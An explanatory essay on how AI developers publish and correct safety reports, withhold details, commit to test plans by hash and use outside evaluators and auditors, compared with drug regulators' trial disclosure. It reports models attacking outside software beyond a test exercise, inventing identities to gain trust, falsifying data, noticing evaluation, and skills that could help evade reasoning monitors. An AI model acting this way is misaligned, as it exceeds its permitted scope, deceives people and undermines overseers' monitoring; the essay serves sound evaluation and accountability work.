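Reports, like models, can change after publication. The log in the Astra card records several changes within a month. Besides the clarifications of 9 September, OpenAI recorded on 22 September that it had revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It also added results for two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, so a card written for one model now also covers products that weren't in the original.

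The HealthBench entry gives the reason for the correction but neither the old scores nor the new ones. Anyone who had quoted an old score would need a saved copy of the card to learn how wrong it was. On 9 September OpenAI also removed a comparison chart from the section on how the model reasons about its graders, "to reduce confusion". Removing it may well have improved the card, but readers can't judge that from the current version.

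The card also notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Astra's card can differ from the one in Sol's own card even if both are correct. Readers comparing cards could easily mistake the difference for a correction.

Anthropic revised its risk update for Mythos Preview three days after publishing it. In one log entry, Anthropic explained that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. This makes the evidence for the monitoring noticeably weaker, and readers would not have learned that from an entry reading "clarified section 5.2.2.1". Anthropic did not state in the log whether it reconsidered its risk rating.

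A useful entry gives the date, the old statement, the new one, the reason and the effect on any determination:

> 4 March, version 1.2. We corrected the score within five attempts from 74% to 71% because six of the successful runs exceeded our computing limit. Our classification has not changed. Version 1.1 is still available.

The EU Code requires a changelog that gives the version number, the date, and how and why the report changed, but this changelog goes in the copy for the AI Office. In California, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The California law has no similar rule for corrections to a transparency report.

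### Withholding

Developers have good reasons to leave some information out of a report, but they also have a bad reason, which is to avoid embarrassment.

| Reason | Example | What the developer can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | How to exploit a flaw that nobody has repaired | The score, the kind of flaw, and the details after the repair |
| Test security | Questions that later models might learn from | The number and format of the questions, and a retired sample |
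| Trade secrets | A method for drawing out better performance | How much the method raised the score, and an outsider's opinion of it |
| Embarrassment | A safeguard that failed, or a reviewer who objected | The fact itself, without any hazardous detail |

A company often has both a safety reason and a reputational reason to withhold the same finding. If testers find a simple trick that defeats its classifiers, for example, publishing the details would be hazardous as well as embarrassing. The company should report that the classifiers failed but withhold the trick. To check its motives, it can ask whether it would have withheld the same kind of detail if the classifiers had worked.

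SB 53 lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The developer decides what is necessary, and no official has to approve the redactions before publication.

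Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A company may remove anything from the public summary that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can therefore check whether the company left out something important, but the public can't.

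Anthropic uses reviewers for a similar purpose. It redacted parts of the Mythos Preview risk update that could help someone misuse the model, or that would reveal commercial information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It gives its reasons for at least some of the redactions in footnotes. An internal Stress-Testing Team and other technical staff can read the full text, and Anthropic said that some outside reviewers would too. It asks all of them to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. This is a good practice because people who can read the redacted text are best placed to spot a self-serving redaction. Its value to the public depends on whether Anthropic publishes the comments, particularly the unfavourable ones. Employees may also hesitate to tell their employer that a redaction is unjustified.

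STREAM instead relies on an independent body to vouch for the hazardous details that a developer leaves out. Readers then have to trust that body, so they need to know what it examined. "An outside expert reviewed our methods" is nearly worthless to them, but from "Two virologists from a government institute read all 60 questions and agreed that they require laboratory experience" they can learn what they would have wanted to learn from the questions.

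### Committing to an unpublished plan

Attestation doesn't do much to address the suspicion that the developer chose its thresholds after seeing the scores. Publishing the test plan beforehand would settle this, but a plan may contain questions or methods that have to stay secret. The developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan before testing, which lets it prove later what the plan contained without revealing it now.

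A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

The invented company would write down its tasks, its scoring rules and its 20% and 60% thresholds, then add a long random string to the end of the file. Before testing, it would publish the file's hash somewhere it can't later alter, such as a public register. After the release it would publish the file itself, and anyone could check whether its hash matches the one published earlier.

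The random string prevents guessing. If outsiders knew everything in the plan except one threshold, a whole number from 0% to 100%, they could hash all 101 possible files and see which one matched. With 128 random bits added, they would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ strings (about 3 × 10³⁸) for each threshold, far more than any computer could try.

If the tasks must stay secret permanently, the company can hash each section of the plan separately, adding a different random string to each, and then reveal the thresholds without revealing the tasks. It could also publish a hash of its full, unredacted report. SB 53 requires the company to keep a copy of that report, and a court that ordered the company to produce it could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

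A matching hash proves only that the file existed when the company published the hash and hasn't changed since. The company could still have run the tests privately first, or published hashes of ten plans with different thresholds and later revealed only the convenient one, or none. To prevent this, it should register one hash for each test, announce when it will reveal the plan, and give a copy to an outside evaluator, who would ideally also run the test. Reuel and colleagues leave such commitments out of their evaluation cards and assign them to preregistration systems, where researchers file a plan before they begin. Such a system would be a natural place for the hashes.

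As a rule of thumb, for anything important that it leaves out, a developer should state what kind of information is missing, why, who outside the company has seen it, and when it will appear, if ever. A company that can't give an honest reason without admitting that the information would make it look bad should publish the information. For its hacking test, the invented company could write:

> We have withheld 188 of the 200 tasks because later models could learn the answers; the other twelve were already public. The outside firm that helped us has read all 200 and agrees that our description of them is fair. We will publish the withheld tasks when we retire the test.

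## Checking a published report

A reader with no access to the company can still check a good deal of a report, using only the text and four steps:

1. Find each claim about safety, including those in the summary and the footnotes.
2. Label it a result, a determination or a release decision. If a sentence contains two of these, split it.
3. Trace the claim to its evidence. A result should lead to a described test, a determination to results and a threshold, and a decision to determinations, safeguards and a named decision-maker.
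4. List the missing links, such as a score with no number of questions, or a conclusion that no stated result could have changed.

The table applies these steps to four claims in the card that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra.

| Claim | Label | Evidence given | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work | Result | 34 flags against 73 in 54,218 tasks | How much misbehaviour the automated judge missed |
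| Astra is better aligned than Sol | Determination | This simulation and a set of alignment tests | Which results would have led to the opposite conclusion |
| The safeguards are sufficient for a public launch | Release decision, though OpenAI calls it a determination | A public summary of an internal Safeguards Report | The full report and the advisory group's recommendation |
| OpenAI will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment | Release decision about future models | Tests in which Astra was harder to monitor than Sol | The limit |

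The third row also shows who was responsible, which OpenAI left out of the overview at the front of the card. According to a sentence in the chapter on dangerous capabilities, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient.

Readers can check some links with arithmetic alone. If Astra and Sol misbehaved equally often, each of the 107 flags in the first row would be equally likely to fall on either model. Astra would then receive 53.5 flags on average, with a standard deviation of √107/2, or about 5.2. It received 34, nearly four standard deviations below that average, so chance is a poor explanation if the flags are independent. The calculation can't show whether the judge missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's.

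Readers can also compare the developer's summary of an outside test with the tester's own account. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, gives the same main figures as OpenAI, including a rise from 27% to 59% in average success on long attack scenarios. It adds that most of the medium and hard challenges on real software remained unsolved, while OpenAI gives only the total, 86 solved out of 226.

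### What only access can settle

Even a careful reader can't detect a test that the developer ran and left out, or a summary that misdescribes its data. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 illustrates this limit. In it, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

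The model's system card adds that five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR, which reviewed this part of the report, learned more because Anthropic shared the questions and a summary of the follow-ups with it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's sentence about all the participants was inaccurate. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people would have produced the same result whether they each put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%.

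### Tests, reviews and audits

"Independently assessed" can describe several quite different pieces of work.

| Outside work | What the outsider does | What it can vouch for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test | Runs its own test on the model | How the tested version behaved in that test | Other behaviour, and the developer's reasoning |
| Review of the developer's reasoning | Reads the developer's argument and the evidence behind it | Whether that evidence supports the conclusion | Evidence that the developer did not share |
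| Audit of the company | Examines systems, records and staff | Whether the company does what it claims or what a standard requires | Whether the standard is strict enough, and anything that changes afterwards |

The Astra card contains several independent tests. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked open-source software outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It sometimes invented identities or made honest contributions first to win the developers' trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside software in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. The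 finding therefore supports weaker claims about real exercises than about simulated ones.

The institute found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities could help a model evade monitors that read its reasoning. But the institute had little time and could not complete tests in which the model acts with tools. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model".

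To its credit, OpenAI published these findings along with their limits. Without that last sentence, a reader could have taken the institute's scores as settling whether monitoring still works. But OpenAI mentions the attacks on outside software only in the alignment chapter. In the overview, it describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both statements may be true, since the institute's passage gives no score for Sol on this test, but someone who read only the overview would come away more reassured.

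SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards with its own set of requests. Astra refused 82.9% of those that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra's responses scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety on the most severe biological requests and 0.970 on those with both harmful and legitimate uses. SecureBio's refusal figure is lower even though it tested a version with safeguards in place, while OpenAI tested the model alone. The two organisations probably disagree about which requests are acceptable. A developer trains its model to follow its own policy, so the model is likely to score higher on the developer's tests, and outside tests are a useful check even when the developer's are honest. SecureBio has also cautioned that the answers it counts as non-refusals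 can differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

In the card, Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo had three days with a near-final version, and Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

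A test that never took place is harder to notice. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK institute access. This is one of the choices Martino Lena wanted developers to record. Readers can spot the gap by comparing the outside testers named in successive cards, but they can't tell whether the company refused, the institute was busy or the launch date came too soon. A developer could remove the doubt by naming any regular tester that did not take part and saying why.

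### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's review of the automated-research argument rates each major claim on whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. This lets an outside reviewer endorse a conclusion without endorsing the argument for it. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because Opus 4.6 had been on public sale for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research.

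A reader could have raised several of METR's objections from the published text. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for every other kind of research, but gave no argument that AI research would be automated first. It also considered only full automation, though progress could still speed up enormously if a model did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

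METR needed access to the survey to raise its objections. Anthropic had named the survey after the capability level at issue and told employees that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead employees to understate the model's capabilities. It suggested neutral wording, more participants and an answer option for chances below 1%.

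METR published two versions of its review in May 2026. The first covers Anthropic's report as it stood, and the second assumes the corrections METR expected. In the second version, METR's objection that the sentence about the participants is inaccurate appears only in an appendix, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. METR recommends the first version. A reader who sees only the corrected report and the second version of the review would learn little about how reliable Anthropic's first drafts are.

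Anthropic could veto publication of METR's whole review, although it made no redactions. The veto limits what readers can infer, because a company with that power could allow only favourable reviews to be published, which would make the published reviews a biased sample. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared and no one had explained why.

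The timing was a bigger weakness. METR began its formal review on 6 March, a month after Opus 4.6 went on sale, and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had given partners the much stronger Mythos Preview, which the review doesn't cover. A review done after a model's release can improve the next report, but it's too late to inform the decision to release that model.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's arguments about sabotage by its models before. In a 2025 pilot, it had access to the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). It again read the unredacted text when it reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In these cases the developer wrote the argument and METR looked for flaws in it, so a risk missing from the developer's account can easily be missing from the review too.

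For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR states at the top that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Every outside review should include such a statement so that readers know whether the published reasoning is the reasoning the reviewer relied on.

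### Levels of assurance

An audit goes further than a test or a review because it covers the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

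The paper recommends level 1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. It recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors would see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risk across the whole organisation, including models that only staff use. Nobody can yet perform an audit at level 3 or 4. METR's reviews of Anthropic would presumably be near level 1, since METR saw much confidential information but still depended on Anthropic's summaries of conversations with its own employees.

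These levels would be useful in a system card because "audited at level 1" is harder to misread than "audited". But they describe confidence in the auditor's findings, not the safety of the company, so an auditor working at level 2 could still find a company unsafe. Customers used to product ratings may well miss the difference.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when one of them stops being true, for example after a new release or a serious incident. Companies that retrain models every few weeks would find this inconvenient, but an undated assurance about software that has since changed is worth very little. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or promote auditing, and would gain influence or income if governments adopted the idea. They disclose their affiliations,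 and their proposal for a separate body to police auditors would constrain their own field.

### Who pays and who may publish

No accepted standard defines an independent evaluator of frontier models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators who work without uniform rules, have far less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards borrowed from older kinds of auditing: disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers.

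Evaluators have not been good at disclosing such things themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a short record to accompany any evaluation, listing who the evaluators were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The paper also scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to 2025. Only three, all from developers, gave any information about how evaluators were chosen or paid. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute gave none.

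This matters more now that developers are embedding outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to do this on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. On 15 October, Anthropic said that six METR employees now had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

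Anthropic gave up the veto it held in the spring. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR keeps the team separate even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. The model architecture is off limits, partly because evaluators may also work for Anthropic's competitors.

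Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and only the upper two may publish without its approval. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, is in the lowest tier. A favourable SecureBio review would therefore be weaker evidence than a favourable METR review, even if SecureBio's work were just as good, because readers couldn't rule out that Anthropic had blocked an unfavourable one. Any card that cites an evaluator should state the evaluator's tier. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

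Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is harder to defend. According to Clubic, Anthropic says that evaluators should own no part of the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the joint business still gives it a reason to keep Anthropic's customers confident.

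Nonprofits that fund their own work avoid this conflict, and Anthropic has discussed such pilots with some of them. But they can't easily grow as fast as the companies they examine, and their donors may have interests of their own. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

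Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whichever side is right, employees who have read about the dismissals may say less to evaluators. METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews, which would help only if the company can't later find out who said what.

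No one outside the companies can yet require any of this. The voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices, but an auditor and an evaluator may do very different work. In California, the bill AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state, and another bill, SB 813, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

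A company can also let someone other than its managers order a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the company's board, may request an external review of a Risk Report. The trust had not requested one for the August report when thezvi (2026) examined that report in *Anthropic Risk Report* and urged the trust to do so next time. A reviewer chosen by the trust would have less reason to worry about pleasing management.

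### Scoring disclosure

Scores that rank developers by how much they disclose are attractive because few people will trace every claim in a 300-page card. Staufer and colleagues gave each of the 20 reports they reviewed 0, 1 or 2 points on nine items: the six parts of an audit card, plus whether the report justified its methods, stated its assumptions and stated its limitations. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what was evaluated (1.25), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15).

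Staufer and colleagues scored reports for thoroughness, not for the quality of the testing. A report could earn full marks for review by admitting that it had no outside review and justifying this. STREAM's scores have the same limit. The Gemini 1.5 paper got the highest audit-card score, 1.44, yet Bowen and colleagues found that Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards on. DeepSeek's V3 report scored 0.56, although they found that it contained no safety tests.

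Indexes of whole companies face a similar problem. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose. One of its pages, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its web crawler follows industry-standard practice on robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner says what crawlers may collect. The quotation shows that Anthropic has made a public commitment, but someone would have to examine the crawler's records to learn whether the statement is true. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on the judgement of an expert panel, which grades each company. Experts can mark down a long but evasive answer, though two panels might grade the same company differently.

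Longer reports probably score somewhat higher on checklists, since they have more chances to mention each item. A high score also shows only that a report can be checked. Checklists are still worth having, because a low score is informative. Mistral's report and DeepSeek's report on its R1 model each scored 0.22, and a reader would find very little to check in either.

A score could discourage padding if it measured the share of safety claims that a reader can trace to evidence using the four steps above. Each vague assurance would then lower the score. But a developer could raise its score by dropping its least supported claims, so the scorer would also need a fixed list of questions, such as whether the model has reached each capability threshold, and would count a missing answer as a failure.

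## How medicines regulators publish trial results and approval decisions

Drug companies, like AI developers, can leave tests with unwelcome results out of their reports. Medicine's main remedy is registration, in which whoever runs a trial lists it publicly before it starts, along with the outcome they will use to judge whether the drug worked.

For a drug sold in the United States, the record has four parts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes two of them.

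| Document | Who writes it | When | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company or researcher running the trial | Before the first patient enrols | That the trial exists, and what its main outcome is |
| Summary of results | The same company or researcher | Within a year of the trial's completion | What the trial found |
| Scientific reviews | Doctors and statisticians at the FDA | While the FDA considers the application | What the regulator's own staff concluded from the data |
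| Decision | A senior FDA official | After the reviews | Whether the FDA approved the drug, and why |

Since 2005, the main group of medical journal editors has refused to publish trials that were not registered before enrolling patients, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 then required the results of many trials to be submitted to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*.

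Naming the main outcome in advance matters because a trial usually measures several things. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat a placebo on any one outcome. If a trial measures ten independent outcomes, the chance of this happening on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Outcomes in a real trial overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a company that chose its main outcome afterwards could still report many failed trials as successes.

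### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

The FDA had its own trial registration system long before the public registration system existed. A company must tell the agency about every trial it intends to use in an application and specify its methods of analysis beforehand. The company later submits the raw data, and FDA statisticians check the results.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's files to find out how much of this evidence had reached doctors. They searched for a journal article on each of the 74 relevant trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. If they found no article on a trial, they wrote to the drug company.

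| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA had judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgment, the drug had failed on the main outcome the company specified in advance. Nine of these articles omitted that outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one.

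The drugs beat placebo overall, but the average effect was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data, compared with 0.41 in the journal articles. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had held back the failed trials or journals had rejected them.

A journal article can also report a result correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the set to 105 trials and found five negative ones whose articles gave the correct numbers but whose abstracts concluded that the treatment worked.

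Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 47% of the trials that were not positive and overstated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 11% and 0.10 for the older drugs. The rules on registration probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have had the same effect without them, and four drugs are a small sample.

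For vilazodone, one of the four, a doctor searching the journals would have found two trials, both positive. The FDA's files contained seven, and the other five were negative. If a drug does nothing, the chance that two trials out of two will favour it is about 0.06%. The chance that at least two out of seven will do so is 1.2%, roughly 19 times as high. A 1.2% chance is still small, and three of the failed trials used only lower doses than the two successful ones, so the FDA had a reasonable case for approving the drug. But doctors were choosing it without knowing that most of its trials had failed.

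In February 2026, FDA leaders announced that approval would by default require one trial instead of two, according to KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*. This makes a complete list of trials even more important, because a useless drug has a 16% chance of at least one success in seven trials.

### A deadline with few consequences

Many sponsors (the companies, universities and hospitals responsible for trials) miss the one-year deadline for submitting results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that about 59% of the trials due to report had missed it, including those that reported late. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* still cited that figure as an upper estimate in 2026. The FDA announced in April 2026 that, in its own analysis, 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no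 results in the database.

Universities do badly too, although the law doesn't cover all their trials. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and put results in a registry for 46%. The median trial had just 50 participants, and a busy doctor with no product to sell may never find time to post the results.

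The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. Turner and colleagues wrote that the fines it could have collected by 2022 exceeded $5 billion. In July 2026, the FDA's enforcement list, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, contained eight formal notices of noncompliance, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

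Cheaper measures, such as reminders, may work better than fines. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. DeVito told The Good Men Project that researchers had been asking for this all along, and that the reminders might scare enough sponsors into reporting. The campaign group UAEM found that the few formal notices had been highly successful. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracker run by DeVito's institute at Oxford, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, ranks sponsors publicly because the FDA doesn't. Anyone can build such a tracker once a law sets a deadline and a register lists who must meet it, but it couldn't cover AI tests that a developer never announced.

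The FDA's own files are much more complete than the public database because a company can't sell its drug without giving the agency the information it asks for, while permission to sell doesn't depend on reporting to the database.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials of identical design. Study 302 suggested that the drug slowed patients' decline, but Study 301 did not. Biogen argued that patients in Study 301 had received less of the effective dose, and supported this with an analysis, done after the trial, of the patients who had received the most.

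The FDA's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, doubted the positive aducanumab trial. According to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*, he thought that patients on placebo might have declined unusually fast and that some patients had realized from side effects that they were on the drug, either of which could make the drug look better than it was.

Over the next seven months, different people answered different questions about the same data.

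| Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside advisory committee, November 2020 | Can Study 302 serve as the primary evidence that the drug works? | Ten against, one uncertain |
| Massie | Is there substantial evidence that the drug slows the disease? | No, and Biogen should run another trial |
| Peter Stein, head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs | Is the clinical evidence enough for standard approval? | No, but another route is appropriate |
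| Internal FDA review council, 2021 | Is the drug's effect on amyloid "reasonably likely" to help patients? | Yes |
| FDA decision, 7 June 2021 | May Biogen sell the drug? | Yes, if it does a further study |

The other route was accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want. The drug clearly reduced amyloid, but the committee had been split on the separate question of whether less amyloid means slower decline, according to RAPS's *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer’s disease*.

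On the day of the approval, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office explained the decision to the committee's chair in a signed memo, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021). Dunn reported the committee's vote against Study 302 and conceded that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval. The agency also released internal memos. In one, quoted by Healthcare Dive, Stein wrote that the clinical evidence was "short of what we would require for standard approval". Advisory Board (2021) reported that the review council thought it unclear whether the drug slowed the disease.

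Outsiders could therefore see exactly where they disagreed with the FDA, which they would have had to guess if it had published only its approval. A critic could accept that aducanumab clears amyloid but reject the inference that patients would benefit. Another could accept that inference but object that the agency had switched to an easier standard after the drug failed the first one.

Janet Woodcock, the acting head of the FDA, blamed "process problems" for the controversy. According to Citeline's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To ‘Process Problems’*, she said that the committee had not voted on accelerated approval and that airing the agency's internal disagreements could have influenced its members. She was right about the vote, though the FDA could have called the committee back and asked. Her complaint about airing disagreements is weaker, because the eleven members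 were judging conflicting trials and had good reason to want the statistician's doubts, provided they also heard the other side.

The process was clearly documented but not independent. The FDA and Biogen had written the committee's briefing document together, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2020) argued that such close collaboration had compromised the reviewers' objectivity. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* reported that, in the released documents, FDA staff also tried at length to answer the committee's criticisms, partly with data from two other experimental drugs. It is hard to tell from documents whether the staff were honestly reconsidering the evidence or looking for reasons to approve the drug. The FDA examined its own dealings with Biogen in an internal review dated 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees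 (2022) cite that review in their staff report on the drug.

### Letters of refusal

When the FDA won't approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. Until 2025 it usually released these letters only if it later approved the drug. For a drug that never reached the market, the public had to rely on the company's account of the letter.

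In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters. One stated aim, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Publishes Over 200 Complete Response Letters in Bid for Transparency* (2025), was to stop companies misrepresenting its reasons for declining to approve their drugs. This batch did little to achieve that, because all the letters concerned drugs that the FDA had since approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) also pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that the vast majority were already on the agency's website.

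That September, the FDA made a smaller but more useful release. It posted 89 previously unpublished letters about applications that were still pending or had been withdrawn by companies, and promised to release future letters promptly after sending them. When it approves a drug, it will also publish any earlier refusals, so that readers can see what changed. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA to publish in real time all Complete Response Letters* notes that the agency redacts confidential commercial information. Even so, one lawyer quoted in RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected* thought the policy might violate the FDA's own disclosure rules. If so, a court or a later commissioner could end it.

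### Clinical reports in Europe

Under a policy that took effect in January 2015, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes redacted versions of the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications, partly so that researchers can re-assess the data. Researchers can therefore check the reports themselves as well as the regulator's summary of them.

The EMA published its first reports under Policy 0070 in October 2016 and suspended the work in December 2018 under its business continuity plans, later making an exception for Covid-19 products (Quigley, 2023, *Policy 0070 relaunch*). According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, publication resumed for drugs with new active substances that received an opinion from the agency's scientific committee in September 2023 or later. By September 2023, nearly five years of applications had built up. In a later presentation, Quigley weighed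 the duty to publish this backlog against the agency's resources.

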